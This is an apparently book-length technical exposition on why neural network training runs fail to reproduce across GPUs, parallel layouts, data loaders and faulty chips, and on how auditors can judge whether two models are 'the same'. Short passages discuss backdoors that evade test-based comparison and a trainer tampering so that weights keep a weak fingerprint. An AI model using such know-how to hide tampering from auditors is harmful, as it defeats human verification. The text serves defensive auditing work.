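In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out these numbers by feeding the chips specially chosen inputs, building a software model, and correcting it until it matched the hardware on millions of random tests. The table gives their results for 16-bit inputs and 32-bit outputs. The last two columns apply these rules to two sums whose exact value is $1+2^{-23}$, the next number after 1 in the 32-bit format.

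| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept | $1 + 2^{-24} + 2^{-24}$ | $1$ plus four times $2^{-25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | $1$ | $1$ |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | $1+2^{-23}$ | $1$ |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | $1+2^{-23}$ | $1+2^{-23}$ |

The gap is wider for 8-bit inputs. The H100's native 8-bit instruction keeps 13 binary places, while the B200 keeps 25. Adding $2^{-14}$ twice to 1 therefore gives 1 on the H100 and about 1.00012 on the B200. The H100 also has an instruction that first converts the 8-bit numbers to 16 bits and uses the more precise unit, so the result on this chip can depend on which instruction the kernel uses.

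AMD's chips also differ from one another in how they add products of 16-bit inputs, as Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The MI100 adds each group of products exactly and rounds once at the end. The MI210 and MI250 round after every pairwise addition. The MI300 series cuts off digits much as NVIDIA's chips do, but then adds the running total separately and rounds some intermediate results downward. The paper concludes that software control can't make the results of these units agree across devices.

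That conclusion is too strong for sums that fit without rounding. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, studied training with 4-bit inputs and found that 99.2% of the matrix results needed at most 24 binary digits in any order of addition. Any manufacturer's unit that can hold 24 digits throughout computes those results exactly. But the remaining results are enough to make two runs differ. When Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on an AMD chip and on an NVIDIA chip with ordinary vendor kernels, using the same starting weights and the same batches, the losses differed at the first step, before any update.

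Several smaller differences between chips have the same effect, and Donaghy and colleagues had to remove each of them to make Open-1B's training repeatable on other hardware:

- **Fused multiply-add.** A chip can compute $a \times b + c$ in one instruction that rounds once, or multiply and add separately and round twice. With three decimal digits, $1.23 \times 1.23 - 1.51$ is 0.0029 in one instruction. In two it is 0, because the product 1.5129 becomes 1.51 before the subtraction. Compilers for different chips make different choices.
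- **Subnormal numbers.** These are so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer digits. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. In the 32-bit format they lie below about $10^{-38}$, but in a common 16-bit format they begin at 0.00006, a size that gradients often have. The matrix cores of AMD's MI210 and MI250 replace these with zero as well, although those of the MI100 and MI300 don't.
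- **Division.** To divide by 3, an ordinary processor carries out the division, while code for an NVIDIA GPU may multiply by a stored value of 1/3. With three digits, 2/3 is 0.667, but $2 \times 0.333$ is 0.666. Nothing changes if the divisor is a power of two. Open-1B, however, trained on six machines, so its averages over machines were affected.
- **Random numbers.** Each platform has its own generator, so a seed that gives one sequence on an Apple GPU gives another on an NVIDIA GPU and a third on an ordinary processor. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the numbers that an operation receives depend on how the program divides it among threads.

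Random numbers can have a larger effect than the other items. Rounding changes the last digits of a weight, but a different random sequence can change all of the initial weights completely. A theorem whose probability is over the seed may cover both runs equally well, since each is a legitimate draw, but the auditor still can't reproduce the file.

### Between GPUs

A large run spreads its sums over many GPUs. In *data parallelism*, every GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then add up their gradients. *Tensor parallelism* divides individual matrix products, often by splitting the sums inside them. *Context parallelism* divides a long passage of text, so that attention's sums over keys run across several GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs changes where these sums split.

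Suppose four examples contribute $1$, $s$, $s$ and $s$ to the gradient of one weight, with $s = 3 \times 2^{-26}$, or about 0.000000045. In the 32-bit format, the gap between 1 and the next number is $2^{-23}$. A single $s$ is less than half of this gap, so adding it to 1 gives 1. If two of them are added together first, their sum is more than half of the gap, so adding it to 1 gives the next number.

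| Layout | Computation | Result | Last four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | $((1+s)+s)+s$ | $1$ | 0000 |
| Two GPUs, two examples each | $(1+s)+(s+s)$ | $1+2^{-23}$ | 0001 |

In the coarser 16-bit format of Open-1B's weights, even contributions of 0.003 would disappear in the same way.

With four GPUs, each holds one of the numbers, and the result depends on the library that combines them. NVIDIA's library, NCCL, usually arranges the GPUs in a ring or a tree. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), it chooses between them by operation type, message size and how the GPUs are connected. In a ring, as *Snoopie* (2026) describes it, the data travels in chunks from each GPU to the next. Each GPU adds its contribution to the chunk, and different chunks start at different GPUs. If the chunk with this weight starts at the GPU that holds the 1, the total is 1. If it starts one GPU later, the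 three small numbers are added together first and the total is $1+2^{-23}$. A tree that pairs neighbours also gives $1+2^{-23}$. With only two GPUs, the library can't affect this sum, because $a+b$ and $b+a$ are equal even in floating-point arithmetic.

Training programs usually pack many gradients into *buckets* before sending them, and a gradient's place in its bucket determines which chunk it travels in. Rhyner and colleagues note that when a program rebuilds its buckets after a change in the number of GPUs, the order of addition can change. The layout also affects which kernels each GPU runs. If each GPU processes fewer examples at a time, its matrices are smaller, and cuBLAS may choose a kernel that splits the sums at different points.

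Low-precision formats add another source of differences. The 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues studied stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale. If each GPU forms blocks from its own part of a matrix, dividing the matrix differently can put a number into a different block, where it may round to a different value before any addition takes place. When the researchers split an 8-billion-weight model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in the 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

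In another experiment they trained the same model for 200 steps and changed the layout every 40 steps. With kernels that round in the usual way, the loss first differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, just after the move to four GPUs. A control run that stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run throughout, so the interruptions weren't the cause.

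Communication can also vary when the layout stays the same. According to Huawei's documentation for its AI chips, the operations that sum data across chips may not repeat exactly in some configurations unless the user switches on a setting. According to a Huawei guide to communication between ordinary processors, a machine that collects totals from several others can wait for all of them and add them in a fixed order, or it can add each one as it arrives. A designer might choose the second method because it is faster, even though the order then depends on the network.

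### Data order and restarts

The causes so far mostly affect rounding. The data pipeline can change which examples go into a batch, and then the gradients would differ even with exact arithmetic.

Donaghy and colleagues point out that the batches from a conventional data loader depend on the number of data-parallel workers. For example, if two workers split eight documents, with one holding 1 to 4 and the other 5 to 8, and each contributes two per step, the first batch contains documents 1, 2, 5 and 6. If four workers hold two documents each and contribute one per step, the first batch contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. If each worker also shuffles its share with its own random-number generator, the batches have even less in common.

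The data order can also vary between identical reruns. Open-1B's loader derives part of its shuffle from a number computed from each data source's name. Python's built-in hash function gives a different number for the same name each time the program starts, so the team used a standard hash instead.

Failures are another source of variation, and long runs have many of them. Open-1B took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examined two days of records from a shared cluster, where jobs can lose their GPUs to other users. Jobs that requested more than eight GPUs accounted for 61.7% of the failures caused by losing GPUs in this way.

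A restart can change the data because loaders work ahead of the GPUs. Separate processes read and prepare examples and hold them in a *prefetch queue*, which is lost if the machine fails. If the checkpoint recorded how far the loader had read instead of how far training had got, the resumed run would skip everything in the queue. The loading processes may also crop or rotate images at random, so their random-number generators run ahead of training too and have to be restored to the point training had reached. Open-1B's checkpoints contain the number of documents used from each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the passage that was only partly filled when the checkpoint was saved.

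A theorem that assumes one complete pass over the data doesn't strictly apply to a run that skipped some examples because of a crash.

After a failure, a run may also resume on fewer GPUs, which changes its layout. Some programs also adjust the batch size or step size to suit the new number of GPUs. Li and colleagues tested two such systems, holding the seed and the declared hyperparameters constant, and got models of different accuracy on different numbers of GPUs. Because the adjustment changes hyperparameters, the resumed run may no longer follow the declared recipe unless the recipe includes the adjustment rule.

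### Three kinds of variation

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's argument that people overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning, since careful seeding and control of concurrency reduce it to well-understood engineering problems. The evidence largely supports this for reruns on the same machines. Rhyner and colleagues got bit-identical results when they repeated their runs on an unchanged layout, even with ordinary rounding. Zhou and colleagues could match runs bit for bit even when the code was several revisions apart. The argument is weaker when the hardware changes, because seeds and a fixed order of addition do not affect how many digits a tensor core keeps.

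An auditor who finds a mismatch should therefore first ask what changed between the two runs. The table follows Rhyner and colleagues' distinction between runs, layouts and hardware.

| What changed | Main sources of variation | Earliest typical sign | What a remedy has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical rerun) | Atomic additions, autotuners, totals added as they arrive, unseeded shuffles, races, faulty chips | Equal loss at the first step, but different gradients | Fix the order of every sum, the choice of every kernel and every random draw on that cluster |
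| Parallelism layout | Sums split at other points, ring or tree, gradient buckets, kernels chosen by matrix size, data divided by worker | A different loss at the first step after the change | Make the sums and the data order independent of the number of GPUs |
| Hardware | Tensor-core precision and rounding, fused multiply-add, subnormal numbers, division, random-number generators | Different initial weights, or a different loss at the first step | Make each operation round identically on every chip, or avoid rounding |

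## How far the runs drift apart, and what should count as the same model

The smallest difference two runs can have is one bit of one weight. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested the effect of such a difference on a 14-layer network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). They fixed every random choice, used deterministic kernels, and trained the network twice, the second time after moving one first-layer weight to a neighbouring 32-bit number (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. After all 500 passes, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks were still different.

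A short calculation shows how such a small difference can grow. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two runs' weights at step $t$. With plain gradient descent and the same batches,

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In directions where the loss curves gently upward, each step shrinks the difference. In directions where it curves downward, each step enlarges it. At 10% per step, a difference of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would reach 1 in about 225 steps, or a little over two passes in this experiment. The loss of a linear classifier never curves downward, and when Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear classifiers, the final test predictions were all identical. With a single hidden layer added, the instability appeared.

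The approximation holds only while the difference is tiny. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that the distance between the weights of paired runs did not grow exponentially during training. Disturbing a single weight early in training reliably drove two otherwise identical runs apart, but a disturbance that small had no such effect later. Summers and Dinneen, however, found that final accuracies varied almost as much when runs began to differ only after 50 passes as when they differed from the start. This is probably because their runs kept receiving different noise until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed each pair once. A rerun with atomic additions also receives new rounding differences at every step.

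### Equal averages, different answers

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks for each source of variation, holding the other sources fixed.

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Nondeterministic kernels in NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
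| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

A rounding difference therefore had about as much effect as a new seed. In 2021, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. Networks that shared a seed and differed only through hardware and software noise disagreed on 14.68% of test images, compared with 14.89% for networks with different seeds and deterministic kernels. The average accuracies were 76.60% and 76.61%, respectively. In another experiment, they put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into one batch and changed only their order. The order wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but the trained networks still gave different predictions.

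Runs can differ more on parts of the data than on the whole. On a dataset with 100 classes, Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on a single class varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy. Sampling noise explains a good part of that, since accuracy on a class with a hundredth of the test images should vary about ten times as much. Rare training examples may also contribute. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 men had the attribute the network was learning to recognize, compared with 22,880 women. The rate at which the network missed the attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much between runs as the overall rate.

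Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. The best and worst test scores were 1.4 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half, so most of their advantage on the first half was luck.

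Jordan's explanation is that each run makes its errors almost independently from image to image. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs misclassify image $i$, independence predicts that the variance of the test error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Only the small excess over this prediction reflects real differences between the networks. From it, Jordan estimated that their accuracies on an unlimited supply of new images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

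This result has exceptions. When Jordan adapted BERT-Large, an older language model, to a small dataset, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points. For ImageNet networks, it was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches, which were not in the training data.

### Measurements on language models

Pretraining loss also varies little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model of 300 million weights five times per setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only rough estimates, but again changing both sources together produced little more variation than changing one. Scores on individual tests vary more than averages. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average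 test scores between 54.0 and 54.5, while scores on one grammar test were spread over 1.6 points.

A model's safety behaviour can depend more on the particular training run than on the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 models of a billion weights each, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds per dataset. They measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around that training. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of the safety examples, their refusal rates correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seeds differed, and to 0.779 when the datasets differed as well.

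Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data order and initial weights, using the same kind of GPU both times. The safety behaviour of the two reruns agreed barely more than that of runs with different seeds, so fixing the seed was not enough to reproduce it.

When Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on AMD and NVIDIA chips with 4-bit inputs, the losses typically differed by 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on program code. The largest gap at a single step was 20.1%. The runs lasted only 200 steps. Each step used one passage, so larger batches would probably have made the gaps somewhat smaller.

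The test itself can cause part of the difference in behaviour. Rhyner and colleagues compared two and four GPUs before any training, so the weights were identical when the 18-fold gap in changed tokens arose between the 4-bit format and BF16 (the 16-bit format of Open-1B's weights). Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model varied by up to nine points with the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation. Anyone who compares two models by test scores should therefore run both on the same machine with the same settings.

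### Reproducing Olmo 3 without matching its bits

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had trained Olmo 3 7B, a language model, on GPUs with PyTorch and published its data, code, checkpoints and training logs. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues repeated the main training phase and the one after it on TPUs, Google's AI chips, with Google's MaxText software. The main phase alone took 1.41 million steps and 5.93 trillion tokens.

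They began with Ai2's initial weights, but bit-for-bit identical results were impossible from the start. With those weights, the two programs agreed on the most likely next token only 98.75% of the time. The team instead aimed to match the loss curve and the scores on held-out data, and reports that it matched both.

The held-out data was essential. At one point, a bug in the data loader caused the new run to memorize training data, which made it seem to be doing better than the original. Someone who compared only the training losses could have mistaken this for an improvement.

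The team also made two deliberate changes. It used a single schedule for the step size where Ai2 had joined two, and it trained on the publicly released version of the data mix. The results still matched, which is good evidence that the recipe is robust, but it also means the comparison could not distinguish two slightly different recipes.

### Three standards of sameness

Suppose an auditor reruns a training recipe and gets weights $W'$, and someone establishes a claim about $W'$. The user holds a different file, $W$. Whether the claim also applies to $W$ depends on what "the same model" means. The strictest standard requires identical bits, a looser one requires the distance $\|W-W'\|$ to be at most a threshold $\tau$, and the loosest requires only equal scores on a set of tests.

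| Claim about $W'$ | Equal bits | Weights within $\tau$ | Equal test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average loss on inputs like the tests | Carries over | If the loss changes slowly enough with the weights | Carries over, within sampling error |
| Good accuracy for a small group | Carries over | Under the same condition | Only if the tests include enough of that group |
| A correct answer to one rare input | Carries over | If the answer has enough margin | Does not carry over |
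| No backdoor | Carries over | Only with a margin for every possible trigger | Does not carry over |

If the two files are identical bit for bit, they define the same function, and only the software that runs them is left to compare. But a match shows only that the model is the same as the rerun, so if the declared training data contain a backdoor, both files will have it.

A distance is harder to interpret. Suppose the weights differ by at most $\tau$, and no output score changes by more than $K$ times the distance between the weights. Then the top answer can't change if its score exceeds the next-highest score by more than $2K\tau$. But $K$ can be enormous in a deep network. If each of 30 layers could double an error, $K$ would be about a billion, and $\tau$ would have to be tiny to guarantee the same answer.

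The same distance can also describe very different changes. Changing every one of Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights by 0.0001, which might be rounding, moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 4. Changing a single weight by 4, which could be tampering, moves it about as far. Swapping two neurons together with their connections moves the weights but leaves the model's function unchanged. Kwok and colleagues compared distance with the *loss barrier*, which is the most the loss rises above the weighted average of the two endpoints' losses along a straight line between two sets of weights. The two measures agreed closely in some settings but not in general.

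Honest full reruns usually end far apart, so a distance threshold works best over short stretches of a run, which is how proof-of-learning uses it.

Equal test scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike on inputs the tests don't contain. If a kind of input occurs once in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including one. A backdoor is harder to catch, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that no ordinary test would contain.

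An auditor could try to tighten this standard by comparing individual answers instead of scores. Requiring two models to agree on all 10,000 random inputs would let the auditor be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.03% of such inputs, but it would also reject all of Summers and Dinneen's honest reruns, which disagreed on more than 10%. A threshold loose enough to accept those reruns would let about 1,000 of the 10,000 answers differ for any reason, including tampering.

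### Whether to accept a statistical reproduction

If a claim is about the training procedure, there is a good case for accepting a rerun that matches the original only statistically. Jordan's results suggest that, in ordinary training, the two runs have nearly the same true accuracy. A bound on the average loss over seeds also applies equally to both.

An independent rerun can also find errors that an exact replay would copy, such as the bug in Open-1B's attention code, because a team with its own code would probably not make the same mistake. The Olmo 3 team used different software and chips, which makes a shared error less likely.

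The argument against relying on a statistical match is that it doesn't establish that the recipe produced this particular model. It shows that the recipe can produce a model with these scores, but another recipe might do so too. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing the dataset lowered the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779, so by that measure a model trained on the wrong data would look much like a rerun on the right data. Other measures may be more revealing, since the dataset explained about half of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse overall, even though it had little influence on which prompts succeeded.

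The user also can't assume that properties other than average accuracy will match. Le and Cao's networks, for example, were almost equally accurate but differed widely in robustness. An auditor needs several honest reruns to know whether a mismatch of a given size is normal, and few auditors could pay for even one at the scale of Olmo 3.

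## Making a run repeat exactly on its own cluster

On an unchanged cluster, a trainer can usually do better than a statistical match and get identical bits. This takes preparation, because nobody can recover a random-number generator's state after the run if the trainer never saved it. The steps, in order, are:

1. Pin the software and the layout. Use the same container image (a packaged copy of the software environment), driver, library versions and number of GPUs, and turn off every autotuner.
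2. Seed every random-number generator, including those on each GPU and in each data-loading process.
3. Switch on the deterministic modes of the framework and its libraries.
4. Fix how the GPUs combine their sums: the algorithm, the arrangement of the GPUs and the gradient buckets.
5. Save the position in the data, the state of every generator and the step-size schedule with each checkpoint, along with the weights and optimizer state.
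6. Run twice from the same start and compare hashes after every step. Then interrupt one run, resume it from a checkpoint, and compare again.

A deterministic run keeps the randomness that learning needs. It still shuffles its data, but in the same way each time, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of faulty chips in ByteDance's training clusters.

The final test should hash weights and gradients, since the loss can match between runs when the gradients already differ. It should also run for a long time. Zhou and colleagues list 20 production failures that they traced by comparing runs. In 13 of them the runs differed from the first step, but in three the first difference came after more than 3,000 steps. The test of resuming also matters, because one of the 20 failures was a naming clash that reset the optimizer's step counter whenever a run resumed.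 Engineers needed three days to find it by hand.

### What the switches do

Steps 1, 3 and 4 mostly involve changing a few settings. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training toolkit Primus, describes one switch that controls several of them. Zhou and colleagues list others for NVIDIA hardware.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms` | PyTorch uses deterministic versions of its own operations |
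| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | NVIDIA's cuDNN library stops choosing kernels by timing them |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` | cuBLAS gets a fixed amount of scratch memory, which keeps its order of addition stable |
| `ROCBLAS_DEFAULT_ATOMICS_MODE=0` | AMD's matrix library stops using atomic additions |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Transformer Engine, a library of kernels for language models, uses only deterministic ones |
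| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | GPUs always combine their sums in a ring |
| `TORCH_COMPILE_DISABLE=1` | PyTorch stops generating its own combined kernels, which can contain races |
| `deterministic_mode` | Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training across many GPUs, uses deterministic kernels |

Primus will not start in Megatron's deterministic mode unless the matching settings are on. This is sensible, because one forgotten setting can make the run nondeterministic. Another of Zhou and colleagues' 20 failures occurred because someone had left a deterministic flag off in the attention code.

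Even with the ring fixed, other parts of communication can vary. Zheng and colleagues found that when a network card fails or a connection slows down, NCCL may detect a different network and change how it divides the data. A run that repeated exactly one day could then fail to repeat the next, on what its owner considers the same cluster. Zhou and colleagues therefore also pin the communication protocol, the topology and the buckets.

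The switches affect only the libraries that implement them. AMD tested DeepSeek-V4, a language model for which Primus has its own kernels, with both the Primus switch and Megatron's deterministic mode on. Two families of those kernels still broke repeatability, both in the backward pass. One of them used atomic additions in attention. The configuration that did repeat replaced the fast attention code with a plain version that stores a score for every pair of tokens, so it fits in memory only for short passages. AMD describes it as a tool for checking correctness, not for training. AMD judged repeatability by comparing the losses of two runs, which is weaker evidence than matching hashes.

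*Mixture-of-experts* models send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Their routing code is a common source of nondeterminism because the number of tokens that reach each expert changes with the data. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the routing kernels to add and store results in a fixed order.

### What determinism costs

AMD advises against deterministic mode in production because it rules out autotuning, compiled kernels and the faster ways of combining sums. But Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. ByteDance's custom kernels probably explain much of the difference, so a trainer who only turns on the deterministic settings should expect a larger slowdown.

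Making a training run deterministic slows attention's backward pass the most. Qiang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 37.9% when they turned on FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. That figure applies only to the backward pass of attention, so if this operation normally took 10% of a training step, the whole step would take about 6% longer. In ordinary large-batch training, matrix products, normalization and attention's forward pass slow down only a little when made deterministic.

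Deterministic mode is slower because the GPU's processors must add their parts of each query's gradient in a fixed order, starting with processor 0, rather than as they finish. In most language models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With four processors, one for each block of keys, processor 0 therefore handles queries 0 to 3, while processor 3 handles only query 3. If every processor works through its queries in ascending order, processor 3 computes its one contribution immediately but must wait to add it, because processor 0 reaches query 3 last.

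DASH, Qiang and colleagues' method, changes the order of the work. In its simplest form, every processor starts at query 3 and works downward. Processor 3 then waits only for three short additions before it can move on to the next *attention head* (one of several parallel copies of the attention calculation). Let $c$ be the time to compute one contribution, $r$ the time to add it, $n$ the number of processors and $m$ the number of heads. The total times are about

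$$T_{\text{up}} = mn(c+r)+(n-1)r, \qquad T_{\text{down}} = \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}+(n-1)r .$$

With many processors and heads, the second is about half the first. For models in which every token attends to every other, DASH starts processor $i$ at query $i$ and returns it to the first query after the last, so no two processors need the same total at once. The order of addition differs from query to query but stays the same in every run.

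On real chips, the gain was at most 1.28-fold for the backward pass of attention and averaged about 5% for a whole layer of the model. The formulas leave out the time processors need to signal each other. This signaling made the wrap-around schedule slightly slower than the original on the longest passages. FlashAttention-3 already fills some of the waiting time with work on other heads.

### Finding faults by comparing bits

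Zhou and colleagues' system, OpGuard, compares a suspect run with a reference run, which can be a repeat of the same run or one that uses an older version of the code or different training software. It computes a fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each major operation, such as a matrix product or an attention block. It then lines up the two runs' fingerprints and reports the first operation where they differ.

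This took about 15 minutes for the race condition that ByteDance's developers had failed to solve in five days. The bug had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years.

Exact comparison was important to this success. When the researchers removed the determinism controls and accepted differences of up to 0.001, the system pinpointed only 7 of the 20 failures. An earlier tool that compares numbers within a tolerance flagged 11, but it narrowed each fault only to a stretch of about 46 kernels on average.

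OpGuard's usual mode makes a run 1.25 to 1.45 times as long, and checking every operation nearly doubles the time. The fingerprint takes little compute because it only records whether the number of ones in each of 32 bit positions is odd or even. Swapping two rows of a matrix leaves it unchanged. Accidental errors rarely preserve the fingerprint, but a dishonest trainer could deliberately make a change that does, so an auditor needs a cryptographic hash instead.

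### When the chip is wrong

Silent data corruption can make a step impossible to reproduce even if the trainer ran it honestly. The trainer records the faulty chip's result, and every healthy machine that repeats the step gets a different result. Later steps still replay correctly because each starts from recorded weights that already include the error.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When replaying the workload that had exposed the fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The errors often depended on the operation, the number format and the size of the numbers. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty chips, and the built-in memory checks showed nothing unusual because the faults were in the arithmetic. Testing chips before use isn't enough, since about 40% of the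 faults appeared around a year after installation.

In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, and the other four looked normal.

Such faults are likely in large runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a monitoring system that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per two million. Zheng and colleagues quote figures from Meta that work out to about one per three million. At the higher rate, a 30-day run on 10,000 GPUs would have about four incidents.

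Several methods can catch the errors during a run. When something looks wrong, Zheng and colleagues' system gives the same batch to two halves of the cluster and compares hashes at a few points, which slows training by 3%. The monitoring system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* runs all the time and adds 0.86% overhead. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, executes every operation twice, partly when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and adds 3 to 14% overhead. If both executions use the same chip, however, this method will miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice.

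Replaying a run on a smaller cluster to save money can give misleading results. Zheng and colleagues found that going from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. Zhou and colleagues describe an incident in which a fault disappeared in a replay on half the machines because the faulty machine wasn't among them.

A trainer who finds a corrupted step during the run can return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the steps since then on healthy machines. If no one finds the error until after the run, the record contains a step that no auditor can confirm, and an auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a chip or a person caused it. As with a race condition, a theorem covers that step only if its proof allows for an arbitrary error in one update.

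### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The run itself therefore produces most of the text the model learns from. If a rounding difference changes one sampled word, the rest of that answer and the next update can change too.

Two programs share the work. One, such as vLLM, generates text quickly, and another, such as Megatron Core, computes the gradients. Both calculate the probability of every generated token, but they divide their sums differently and so usually disagree slightly. For token $a_t$ following text $s_t$, the mismatch is

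$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is a problem for the assumptions link. A theorem may assume that the text comes from the same distribution whose gradient the trainer computes. That assumption is false when $\delta_t$ isn't zero, and replaying the run exactly will reproduce the violation.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that the mismatch between generator and trainer on a typical token was 65 to 96% as large as the change that one training step makes. The mismatch is also lopsided, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. Tolerating very small differences doesn't help, because changing one number in one token's input by a single rounding unit moved the probabilities of later tokens almost as far apart as in two unmodified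 programs.

Thinking Machines introduced *batch-invariant kernels*, which remove one cause of nondeterminism. A program that generates model outputs handles many requests together, and ordinary kernels may split their sums differently when the number of requests changes. A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests there are, typically by computing each sum on one processor.

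These kernels don't help when the number of GPUs that share a matrix product changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this with a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts:

$$((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4))+((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)).$$

One GPU can compute the whole sum, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each. The additions are grouped the same way in every case, so the result is identical bit for bit. The researchers ran an 8-billion-weight model in 12 configurations with the same seeds. On a set of competition problems, ordinary kernels produced 12 different answers per problem, batch-invariant kernels about 8, and the tree kernels one. Generating text took 22 to 63% longer with the tree kernels, and batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of that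 increase.

Forcing both programs to use one order can slow training far more. Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of up to 91% of throughput with one such system, which couldn't divide its text generation among GPUs in the usual ways. Their own system, Unimatch, lets each program keep its layout and removes the sums whose order matters. Where it can, it gives each GPU complete entries of a matrix product, so the GPUs have nothing to add together. Elsewhere it converts the numbers to integers, which add exactly in any order. In the earlier example of $1+s+s+s$ with $s = 3\times 2^{-26}$, counting in units of $2^{-26}$ turns the sum into $67{,}108{,}864+3+3+3$, which is $67{,}108{,}873$ wherever the brackets go. The unit must be chosen before all the numbers are known, so Unimatch uses rules that both programs can apply to what they already have.

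With Unimatch, the two programs computed the same probability for every one of the 16.6 billion tokens generated over 300 training steps. In timing tests, a step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as without it. The unmodified programs computed different probabilities for 88.2% of tokens. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2% in their run, while it reached 36.7% in the Unimatch run. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

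Agreement between the two programs isn't enough to make the run repeat. Unimatch guarantees the probabilities but not the gradients, so the trainer also needs a deterministic backward pass. The documentation for vime, a reinforcement-learning framework, describes how to combine vLLM's batch-invariant mode with Megatron's deterministic mode. Its example trains a small model, with half a billion weights, on school mathematics.

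If the model searches the web or runs a program with a time limit while it writes, the result may be different the next time, and no setting can prevent this. Many systems are also *asynchronous*, meaning that some machines keep generating answers while others train. Timing then determines which version of the weights produced an answer and which answers reach the next batch.

The trainer should therefore log each prompt, every generated token, every tool output, the score, the version of the weights that produced the answer, and the batch that used it. This takes little storage. At four bytes per token, all the text from the Unimatch run would fill about 66 gigabytes, roughly as much as four checkpoints of Open-1B.

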